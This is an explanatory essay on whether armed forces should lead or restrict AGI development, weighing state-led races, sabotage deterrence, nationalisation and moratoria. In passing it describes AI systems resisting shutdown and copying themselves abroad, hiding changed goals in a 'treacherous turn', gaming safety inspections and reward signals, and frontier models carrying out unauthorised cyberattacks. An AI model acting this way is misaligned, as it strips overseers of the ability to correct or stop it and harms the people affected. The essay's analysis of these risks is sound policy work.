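# Should the military lead or restrict the development of artificial general intelligence?

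## What AGI is, and what it would mean for a military to lead or restrict it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Researchers disagree about whether it exists yet. Several companies are openly trying to build it, and many officials in Washington treat the effort as a contest with China. That raises the question of whether armed forces should lead the work, restrict it or stay out of it.

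### The basic terms

The definition above follows Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A single system that could argue an appeal, repair a bank's software and design a drug trial, each as well as a leading specialist, would largely meet it. According to the editors of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, most contributors had in mind a system that works at or above human level, over a general range of tasks, with some autonomy. IBM's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), is much harder to meet because it requires human level "across any task". In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI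 but did not define the term in the legislation (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). Without an agreed definition, people would dispute when a rule meant to take effect "when AGI arrives" should apply.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every cognitive domain. It might, for example, finish in a week a programme of weapons research that would take the world's laboratories a decade. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They also describe how it could arise through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI helps engineers build better AI, which in turn helps them more. Whether that would happen quickly, or at all, is disputed.

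"Superintelligence" now has a second meaning in Washington. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for the time being, so an agency's customer-service chatbot counts as superintelligence. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still write "AI". Arguments about war and human survival depend on the older, stronger meaning.

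Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system, for example because it copied itself onto computers in several countries before its operators tried to switch it off. During training, developers reward behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A system that came out of training with a goal they didn't intend would have a reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown would defeat almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues think it is uncertain how often this would end badly. Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, are much more pessimistic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. People also use the phrase for smaller events.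 The Cato Institute, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, applies it to an incident at OpenAI in 2026 that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A decisive military advantage is a lead so large that rivals, including nuclear powers, could no longer deter or resist its holder. A state would have one if its AI could track every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher at once, so that the enemy could no longer threaten to retaliate. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could deliver this, because nobody could test a disarming strike beforehand and the defender could use decoys, random movements and systems cut off from any network. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that even if Fearon is right, leaders may act on the fear that AGI could provide such an advantage.

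In an AGI race, each state or company speeds up because it fears that a rival will reach AGI first. Between states, a race can grow out of a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. If the United States moved its best laboratories onto army bases to keep spies out, China might think it was preparing to attack and speed up its own programme. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. For instance, two governments might both want a pause but carry on because neither can inspect the other's data centres.

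### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and the US government is their customer and increasingly their gatekeeper. The leading American firms include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. All five signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House this autumn, according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. Their newest models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon, which the newsletter writer Zvi surveyed in November in *AI #195*. Such models solve long, many-step problems on their own and write their developers' internal code. They have also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's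 Worst Harms* (2026) recounts. In November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, for generations the most famous open problem in mathematics, and by the time of Zvi's *AI #196* Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof by more than 99%. Zvi thinks superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told senators in May that the United States led China by six to twelve months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

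### What a military can do

Military leadership of an AGI project could mean leadership by a defence ministry, with generals making none of the important decisions. Where armed forces are under civilian control, elected or appointed civilians decide what they do and what weapons they get. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, answers to a civilian secretary. It includes the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also works on computer security.

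In the fullest role, the military would build AGI itself by hiring the researchers, owning the data centres and training the models. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for something close to this, modelled on the Manhattan Project that made the atomic bomb. The Pentagon has so far relied on industry instead. In September 2026 its digital and AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of harnessing the "commercial dominance" of American laboratories, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The committee that Congress created in 2025 is a planning body whose members include the second-ranking officers of the services. It must work out how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern systems that approach AGI, and what rivals are doing to reach AGI. Its report is due by 31 January 2027.

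An armed force can also pay others to build AI and tell them what it needs. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Its requirements can include how a model behaves. Documents that The Intercept obtained through a public-records lawsuit show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines an instruction (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). By September the department had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Still, the four contracts come to at most $800 million, and Michael told the senators that American laboratories will have spent hundreds of billions within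 a couple of years. On those figures, the Pentagon is a minor funder of frontier AI.

If the state took over AI companies, a military could direct them. A centralised AGI project is a single national effort, run or directed by the state, that absorbs or replaces competing companies. The United States has no such project. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for public ownership, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it. Nationalisation would not necessarily put the military in charge, since a civilian ministry could hold the companies instead.

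The Pentagon's most visible role is buying finished models. On 31 August 2026 it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Stanley says that up to two million people use the portal each week, whereas perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI before. A buyer does not choose what a laboratory builds next, but it may clash with the seller over permitted uses, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026 over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

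A military can guard laboratories against theft. According to Lawfare, Congress has told the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. A thief would mainly want a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because they are enough to run a copy. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

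A state can also try to stop rivals by refusing to sell them advanced chips, hacking their computers to spoil training runs, or bombing their data centres. The military would do only some of this. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles export controls, and spies could carry out much of the sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have developed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

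Vetting models at home is a newer job. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the NSA decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order makes this voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but the administration has been firmer in practice. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited its GPT-5.6 models at first to users whom the government had vetted. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

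Lastly, rules can bind the military itself. Congress has barred the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, with case-by-case waivers, according to Legis1. Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons, but it is department policy, so the department can rewrite it. Michael told the senators that it "absolutely needs updating". The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, calls for firmer limits in the next defence act. Contracts can also set limits. OpenAI's forbid the Pentagon from using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These rules all concern the AI the military uses, and none would stop it from building AGI.

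### Leading and restricting at once

A military can both lead and restrict the development of AGI. A defence ministry might pay its own country's laboratories to work faster while sabotaging a data centre abroad. The Pentagon already does milder versions of both. In September Stanley rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", while the 2025 law requires the department's planners to develop ways of countering an adversary's AGI. The NSA, which is part of the department, also helps decide which American models the government checks before release.

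A restriction may target a foreign rival, a company at home or the armed forces themselves, and someone who favours restricting one of these may oppose restricting the other two. A rival government is unlikely to make these distinctions. The Chinese government could easily see faster AGI work in California and a ban on chip sales to China as one plan.

### The main positions

Five broad answers recur in the debate. Four match scenarios that Barnett and Scher describe: a global halt, a US national project, private development under light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten sabotage. The fifth is an international project. The closest proposal in the RAND collection is Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would enforce shared standards but not build AGI itself.

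| Position | What would happen | Likely part for armed forces | A holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-led race | The government drives a national effort to reach AGI first | Build, fund or direct the work | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| Private development with state checks | Companies build; the state tests their models | Buy, vet and guard | OpenAI |
| Deterrence by sabotage | States threaten to wreck any rival's bid for dominance | Make the threat credible | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
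| International project | States share the work, or at least the rules for it | Keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI | Vaynman and Volpe (nearest case) |
| Moratorium | The world halts frontier development until it can safely resume | Stop their own frontier work and perhaps help enforce the halt | Barnett and Scher |

People move between these positions. Barnett and Scher trace the idea of a US national project partly to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. One arrangement might also turn into another. Barnett and Scher ask what could lead states from mutual threats of sabotage to an agreement that each could verify.

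## The argument against leaving AGI to scientists and soldiers

One objection to several of these positions is that AGI shaped only by scientists and soldiers would be dangerous whichever nation led. This applies most obviously to a state-led race, in which researchers and officers would do most of the work. It also applies to a standoff of mutual sabotage, which would depend heavily on the same two groups to judge when a rival's laboratory had become a threat.

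### Zweibelson's warning

Ben Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, makes part of this case from inside the American defence establishment. He is a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, but he wrote the article in his own name. Marine Corps University Press published it in February. He defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, which most other writers would call superintelligence. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) thought even human-level AI was decades away, if it was possible at all, but by 2026 he regarded 2027–30 as the crucial window.

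Zweibelson argues that AGI would be the first superweapon that could change its own purpose. A nuclear bomb cannot, so humans alone would be to blame if a nuclear war destroyed humanity. AGI might drop the goal its makers gave it and hide the change from them, which Zweibelson, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls a "treacherous turn". Its makers would struggle to notice, because engineers train AI models rather than design them part by part. Mechanics can find the broken component when a car's brakes fail, but nobody can say which of the billions of numbers in the car's AI were responsible for a fatal decision. Zweibelson expects people to understand even less about a system far smarter than they are.

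He also takes the word "singleton" from Bostrom, who uses it for a single agency that makes the highest-level decisions for a whole civilisation. Zweibelson (2023) explains in *The Singleton Paradox* that it need not be an AI, and that a political movement that united the world could count. In the 2026 article it is an AGI that a country allows to run its affairs, perhaps because it has already cured cancer and ended poverty. Zweibelson thinks that if such a system arose in Berkeley and detected a rival about to emerge in Beijing, it would try to eliminate the rival whatever the consequences. The people under it would never know whether it was protecting, deceiving or imprisoning them. Much of this depends on the assumption that a superintelligence would tolerate no competitor. Zweibelson takes that assumption from Bostrom and others and hardly defends it. Two systems that could each do the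 other great damage might bargain instead.

War between such systems might take place without humans being aware of it. Zweibelson calls this "phantasmal war", and it would target a population's shared sense of what is real. In one of his fictional scenarios, set in 2030, China prepares to invade Taiwan, and 80 per cent of Taiwanese people lose the wish to resist almost overnight. The only pattern outsiders can find is that the other 20 per cent seem to make little use of computers or certain social media, because of age, disability or lack of money. He also cites a real but far more limited case, in which scammers used AI to impersonate a Philadelphia woman's granddaughter.

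Zweibelson also warns that the winner of the race may be destroyed. His article opens with a story in which the United States hands its defences to its AGI on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours, China's AGI decides that an attack is almost certain and responds. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, and neither country is sure who won. He concludes that the democracies could win the race and earn a "ring-side ticket" to their own destruction.

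He still wants them to win it, and he calls for sanctions, export controls and much tighter secrecy around laboratories. He argues, drawing on Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on a government AGI project, that a lead of three to six months over China might be too short to proceed carefully, while one or two years could be enough. Andrea Miotti starts from the same contrast with nuclear weapons in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, but concludes that governments should prohibit the technology.

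Zweibelson argues that military officers should explain to politicians, companies and academics why AGI differs from earlier weapons. He criticises his own profession for clinging to nineteenth-century theories of war, and he faults scientists and the commercial sector for "naïve altruism" in treating AGI as one more product on the open market. But he never says that scientists and soldiers together are the wrong people to shape AGI.

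### Who else comes close

No single source seems to make the full argument that AGI should not be left to scientists and soldiers. The Jakarta Post's *Those who most need to understand AI don't get it* (2026), an essay by a software entrepreneur, adapts the saying that war is too important to be left to the generals, arguing that AI is too important for its inventors alone to control. It mentions generals only in that comparison. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that engineers, companies and policymakers should not govern AI by themselves, and calls for broad democratic deliberation.

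In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (2026), Kritski and Almeida argue that societies cannot leave the regulation of military AI solely to governments, armed forces or technology companies. Their subject is autonomous weapons, though, and they set aside the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity as a fantasy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which advises on how to run an American project, accepts that powerful and uncontrolled AI could pose extreme risks wherever it was built.

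Distrust of both soldiers and scientists is much older than AGI. In his farewell address as US president in January 1961, Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, warned that a "military-industrial complex" of armed forces and arms manufacturers could gain unwarranted influence over government. He also warned, in a less often quoted passage, that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". He thought money tied science to the state, because government contracts were becoming a substitute for curiosity. He looked to alert and knowledgeable citizens to guard against the military-industrial complex, and to statesmen to balance science with other interests.

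Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966, was similarly suspicious of his own field. According to Kritski and Almeida, he thought AI was too important to leave solely to computer scientists and wanted philosophers and social scientists involved. He expected armed forces to adapt civilian advances routinely. He also feared that systems built for efficiency would weaken human judgement and make it less clear who was responsible for decisions.

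Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, offered an explanation of why experts might go wrong in this way. He used the term "technical rationality" for the belief that professional skill consists of applying scientific research to practical problems. Zweibelson uses the idea to argue that modern organisations overrate scientific methods, and even imitations of them, compared with other kinds of knowledge. They neglect, among other things, the choice of problem. In his earlier article on singletons, Zweibelson quotes Elizabeth Kinsella, who observes that practitioners set the problems they go on to solve, and that professional schools often don't teach this. A laboratory could set itself the problem of reaching AGI before China, and solve it, without anyone having asked whether it was the right problem.

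### The claim in five premises

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. AGI would affect everyone.
2. Scientists aim at discovery, and soldiers aim at advantage over an enemy.
3. Neither aim secures human control of AGI or the consent of the people it would affect.
4. A race removes the time in which anyone could correct this.
5. A system out of control would harm all nations alike.

Therefore, AGI shaped only by scientists and soldiers would be dangerous whichever nation led.

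**AGI would affect everyone.** This is hard to deny if AGI arrives. *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's essay against building it, predicts sudden disruption of work and a concentration of power that might exceed that of nation states. It is less obvious that everyone should therefore have a say. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the democratic principle that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people affected. Yet democracies let central bankers set interest rates, which also affect everyone. Central bankers work under a mandate that elected politicians wrote and can rewrite, and AGI developers have nothing comparable. Even if Congress gave them one, American voters could not consent on behalf of Indians or Brazilians. The premise that AGI would affect everyone supports the words "whichever nation led" better than it supports any particular way of consulting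 people.

**Scientists aim at discovery.** Many of the people warning about AGI are scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he recently said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. It also reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three men behind MAIM, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of a self-improving system. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, saying that the laboratories were gambling with everyone's lives (Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*).

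So the premise is wrong about what scientists want, though it is more accurate about what their jobs reward. Wang gave his warning while running AI at one of the competing companies, and a laboratory can keep racing even if many of its staff would rather it stopped.

**Soldiers aim at advantage over an enemy.** In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues that any military that keeps humans in the loop will lose a war against one that does not, because each pause for a human decision would give the enemy's AGI time to destroy the slower side's forces. Officers would write down their intentions beforehand, probably in tens of thousands of pages, and the system would then fight the opening campaign alone, with no moral limits except those the officers had remembered to include. Lacey does want a human to decide whether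 to start the war, but an officer persuaded by his argument would treat human control as a weakness to remove.

Armed forces also have strong safety traditions. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with all 129 men aboard, the US Navy set up a certification programme called SUBSAFE within months, and it has never lost a submarine certified under it. AI companies, whose models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks this year, have no comparable record. Santomauro (2026), in *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses*, draws on his own service in submarines, where crews learn that bad news has to reach the captain fast. But he credits the Navy's success partly to openness with Congress, and says the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons means little unless somebody outside the chain of command can check that officers follow it. SUBSAFE would also be hard to apply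 to AGI because an AI system, unlike a submarine's hull, might try to game its inspections. And the Navy could learn from a wreck, whereas losing control of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to learn from it.

**Neither aim secures control or consent.** Control and consent are separate problems, and wider participation helps mainly with consent. If a government added philosophers, trade unionists and a citizens' assembly to its AGI project, the public might trust the project more, but the newcomers would know no better than the engineers how to make a superintelligence do what people intend. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls this an open research problem that may take more than a few years to solve. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which favours democratic control, also separates the two problems. It treats alignment, meaning getting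 a system to behave as intended, as only one component of collective control, alongside questions such as who takes part and which design decisions they can influence.

Outsiders could change the decision about whether to continue. *Safety Features* urges the leaders of an American project to keep open the option to stop trying to build AGI quickly if they learn they cannot do it safely. Scientists who have spent their careers on the project, or generals whose war plans depend on it, may find that option hard to take. Someone with no stake in success might find it easier, provided the experts told them the truth about the risks.

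The premise about consent is a little unfair to soldiers. In a country with civilian control, officers, unlike company executives, answer to politicians whom voters can remove. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) examines the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which ranks the company above the businesses and individuals who use the model. The article argues that publishing the document makes it transparent but does not give it democratic authorisation.

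The claim's largest omission is the companies that build the systems. They aim to earn revenue and beat competitors as well as make discoveries. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Zweibelson quotes, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everybody, and no climber knows where the top is. O'Sullivan (2025) adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe.

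Eisenhower warned of a "military-industrial complex", but the argument against leaving AGI to scientists and soldiers leaves out industry. Including industry strengthens the argument, because it then covers the people who do the work. It also makes the argument harder to act on, because those people include nearly everyone who knows how to build AGI.

**A race removes the time for correction.** Kritski and Almeida report that American and Chinese officials met in May 2026 to discuss AI, but that each government still fears restraint would give the other an advantage. They want democratic institutions in place before competition makes public participation impossible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the case for racing assumes that another actor is racing or is likely to. Washington would hurry just as much if it were mistaken about China.

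An objection follows from Zweibelson's reasoning about leads. A country two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety, so racing hard now might leave more time for it later. This works only if the leader knows how far ahead it is, keeps spies from stealing its models, and then actually slows down. Slowing down might be the hardest of the three for a government that has spent years treating second place as ruinous.

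**A system out of control would harm all nations alike.** The phrase "whichever nation led" depends on this premise, which holds only for the worst cases. Rendall and colleagues describe one, in which a superintelligence escapes its makers and comes to rule over states. It would then make no difference which nation had built it. A lesser failure, such as a military system wrecking an enemy country's electricity grid, would hurt some people far more than others. Deliberate misuse, such as the AI-aided cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids that Kritski and Almeida mention, is intended to hurt some people more than others.

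Shared harm may not lead states to cooperate. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that a state may accept the risk of extinction and race anyway, because extinction would affect everyone but only the winner would gain supremacy.

### Lindsay's sceptical reply

All of this assumes that AGI is coming and would be as powerful as predicted. Jon Lindsay, who teaches international affairs and cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that talk about AGI has become a kind of religion (*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, 2025). Lindsay wrote three months before Zweibelson's article appeared, but the criticism fits it closely. Eschatology is the study of the end times, and Zweibelson calls his own theory "techno-eschatology". He bases it on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport's account of belief in a final war that ends all wars.

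Lindsay first objects that Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie contradict themselves in a book on AI by predicting both that it will determine order in the world and that it will destabilise everything indiscriminately. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lindsay thinks such writers can reach whatever conclusion they like. This is the weakest part of the essay, because a doctor who warns that a drug may cure or kill a patient is expressing uncertainty, not contradicting himself.

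Lindsay's argument about interests is better. AI companies attract investment by promising AGI, and the safety rules they ask for would make it harder for smaller companies to compete. Defence contractors and the Pentagon's buyers benefit from the prospect of China winning. This argument supports the suspicion that laboratories and armed forces serve their own ends, and accepting it doesn't require a belief in superintelligence.

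Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. The forecast draws on the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 remark that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay argues that a machine with no commitments cannot supply the judgement about goals and values on which military decisions depend, however well it collects data or aims weapons. The forecast looks much less plausible now. Lindsay allowed that machines can beat people at specific tasks, such as chess and Go, and could count mathematics as another. But the current models that prove theorems also write most kinds of software and run long projects unaided, and at some point a system can do so many specific tasks that "general" is the natural word for it. A system could also be dangerous without caring about anything, if it pursued the wrong goal well.

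Another sceptical essay, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, replies to Miotti that an AI able to design a deadly virus could also help to design the vaccine, so slowing its development might lead to more deaths. The essay still opposes entrusting unfettered development to companies driven by profit. Lindsay also worries about how armed forces use ordinary AI. For example, overconfident leaders could stumble into long wars that AI fails to win, and officers could become so dependent on it that they lose the habit of reading and thinking for themselves.

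## The case for a state or military project, and the replies

Someone who expects AGI soon may conclude that the state should build it because it is too dangerous to leave to companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of his online essay *Situational Awareness*. He reasons that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage, that companies cannot protect it from foreign spies, and that no private firm should command such power. He adds that a single national project could slow down for safety when competing companies could not.

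### What the proposals ask for

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security, took up the idea in November 2024. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. The commissioners approved the whole report unanimously, according to Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*.

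The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so that a firm could start building a vast data centre knowing that the government would still be paying for it later. It also proposed that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which defence orders American suppliers fill first. A chipmaker that could not fill both a DX order and a commercial order on time would have to put the DX order first.

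Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies. The commission left the rest to the executive branch. The companies would still build AGI, and the military's only stated role would be to give them priority for supplies. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the ratings, could be used much more broadly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that it might let a president direct so many chips to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model, although it is contested whether this would work in practice.

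The commission was vague about the target. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first half of this definition and fail the second. The commission still used the definition in March 2026, in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's open AI models. Its 2024 report gave no evidence in almost 800 pages that China was racing to AGI. The technology proposals in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) were more specific, and included tracking technology for exported chips and a national goal of leading in quantum computing by 2030. The commission put a further recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, in a classified annex.

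Aschenbrenner imagines a closer arrangement than a set of contracts. The leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He does not insist on literal nationalisation, and the Pentagon might deal with the merged laboratory as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

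### Would AGI decide wars?

Aschenbrenner bases the military argument on an analogy with the 1991 Gulf War, in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its soldiers had dug in. The American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner then supposes that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give as large a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

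Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would overcome even nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. James Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike, in the RAND collection, apply here. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown frictions might slow everything down. That matters because his argument depends on a country inventing, manufacturing and deploying the new weapons before its rival catches up. Technical superiority also decides fewer wars than the Gulf War suggests. The United States was far more advanced than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in defeat, because it would spend only so much on a limited war.

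Even if AGI would be militarily decisive, it would not follow that the state has to build it. Armies depend completely on electricity, steel, computers and jet engines, and the American government kept its military superiority in all of them without taking over the industries. It bought the general technology on the open market and guarded the last few steps toward a weapon, such as the design of a stealth bomber. Somebody who understands jet engines cannot build a B-2 without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controls most of the chain from the material to the finished bomb.

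So the dispute depends partly on whether AGI would be more like a bomb or more like electricity. If a model needs secret data, special equipment and trained users before it is much use in war, the Pentagon can buy the model and guard the rest. If anyone who copied the model could immediately use it to break into a power grid, the model itself needs guarding. The systems of 2026 resemble both. The Pentagon uses them through a portal for all kinds of staff work, much as it uses electricity, but they have also carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised. This is a reason for the state to control who gets the most dangerous models and how well their owners protect them, which it can do without owning the laboratories.

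Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to flourish after a government project. His example is Boeing, which built bombers for the air force and then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner, but Boeing was a private company throughout.

### Could companies keep the secret?

Aschenbrenner's argument about espionage is stronger. He says that on the current course American laboratories might as well hand superintelligence to the Chinese Communist Party. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which studies how to set up and secure a national project, concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier laboratories already. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more cautious RAND report, which found that without the government's help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

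That help would be intrusive. Aschenbrenner expects that researchers would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in the sealed rooms governments use for classified material, and have less freedom to leave their jobs. The government would also guard the data centres against physical attack. He thinks security alone is enough reason for a government project.

One obvious reply is that a spy inside a merged project could steal everything, whereas a spy who gets into one of five competing laboratories today can steal only that laboratory's methods and models. A merger would leave guards fewer entrances to watch, which is a real advantage, but it would also put the country's best people and ideas in one place. *America's Superintelligence Project* adds that a national project could inherit a supply chain that China has already compromised, and government control would not remove tampered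 components from the servers.

The government could also protect the laboratories without merging them. It could vet their staff, share intelligence with them and post guards at their data centres, as a condition of contracts or by law. Aschenbrenner would answer that a firm under restrictions that severe is private only in name. He may be right, but if the state guards five firms instead of merging them, five sets of managers still make separate decisions.

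Secrecy may also gain less time than he expected. He predicted that openly published models would fall a couple of years behind, and *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades that prediction clearly wrong. Of the seven others it grades, it finds three on track, two open and two too early to judge. If foreign companies can publish models close to the frontier, even perfect security at American laboratories would protect only a short lead, and China would need fewer stolen secrets to keep up.

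### Who should command it?

Aschenbrenner finds it absurd that a chief executive might command the most powerful weapon in the world. Private companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them hold a finished one. He argues that once AI does most of a laboratory's work, the laboratory's chief executive could stage a coup without any employees' cooperation. Governments, by contrast, have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have lasted for centuries. He says the special boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

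Robert Maginnis, who spent decades in the Pentagon, makes a narrower version of the argument in a 2026 Fox News opinion piece about the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He argues that no private corporation should have an effective veto over how America defends itself, and that the government should own its core military algorithms. But he also wants Congress to restrict domestic surveillance and require human control over lethal force. These limits are close to Anthropic's, and he objects mainly to a company setting them.

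Maginnis is right that elected politicians should decide how a democracy fights. But a supplier has a veto only if the buyer has no alternative. The Pentagon's portal offers models from three other companies, so it loses only some time and quality if one company refuses. A merger would leave one supplier, and the government would have to own or control it to avoid the dependence he fears. The remedy he actually proposes, a government staff that builds AI for classified work, could exist alongside private laboratories.

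The argument from old institutions has a deeper problem, which appears in Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship. He says that a dictator with superintelligence would have perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police, and so would not need to fear coups or uprisings. An American president with the same machines would not need generals who can refuse illegal orders either. Voters, judges and Congress would remain, but these checks have always worked partly because a ruler needs thousands of people to carry out an order, and some of them may refuse. Moving AGI from a company to the state would therefore secure civilian control only if the project had new checks built in. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a project plan how it would respond to a coup by its own members.

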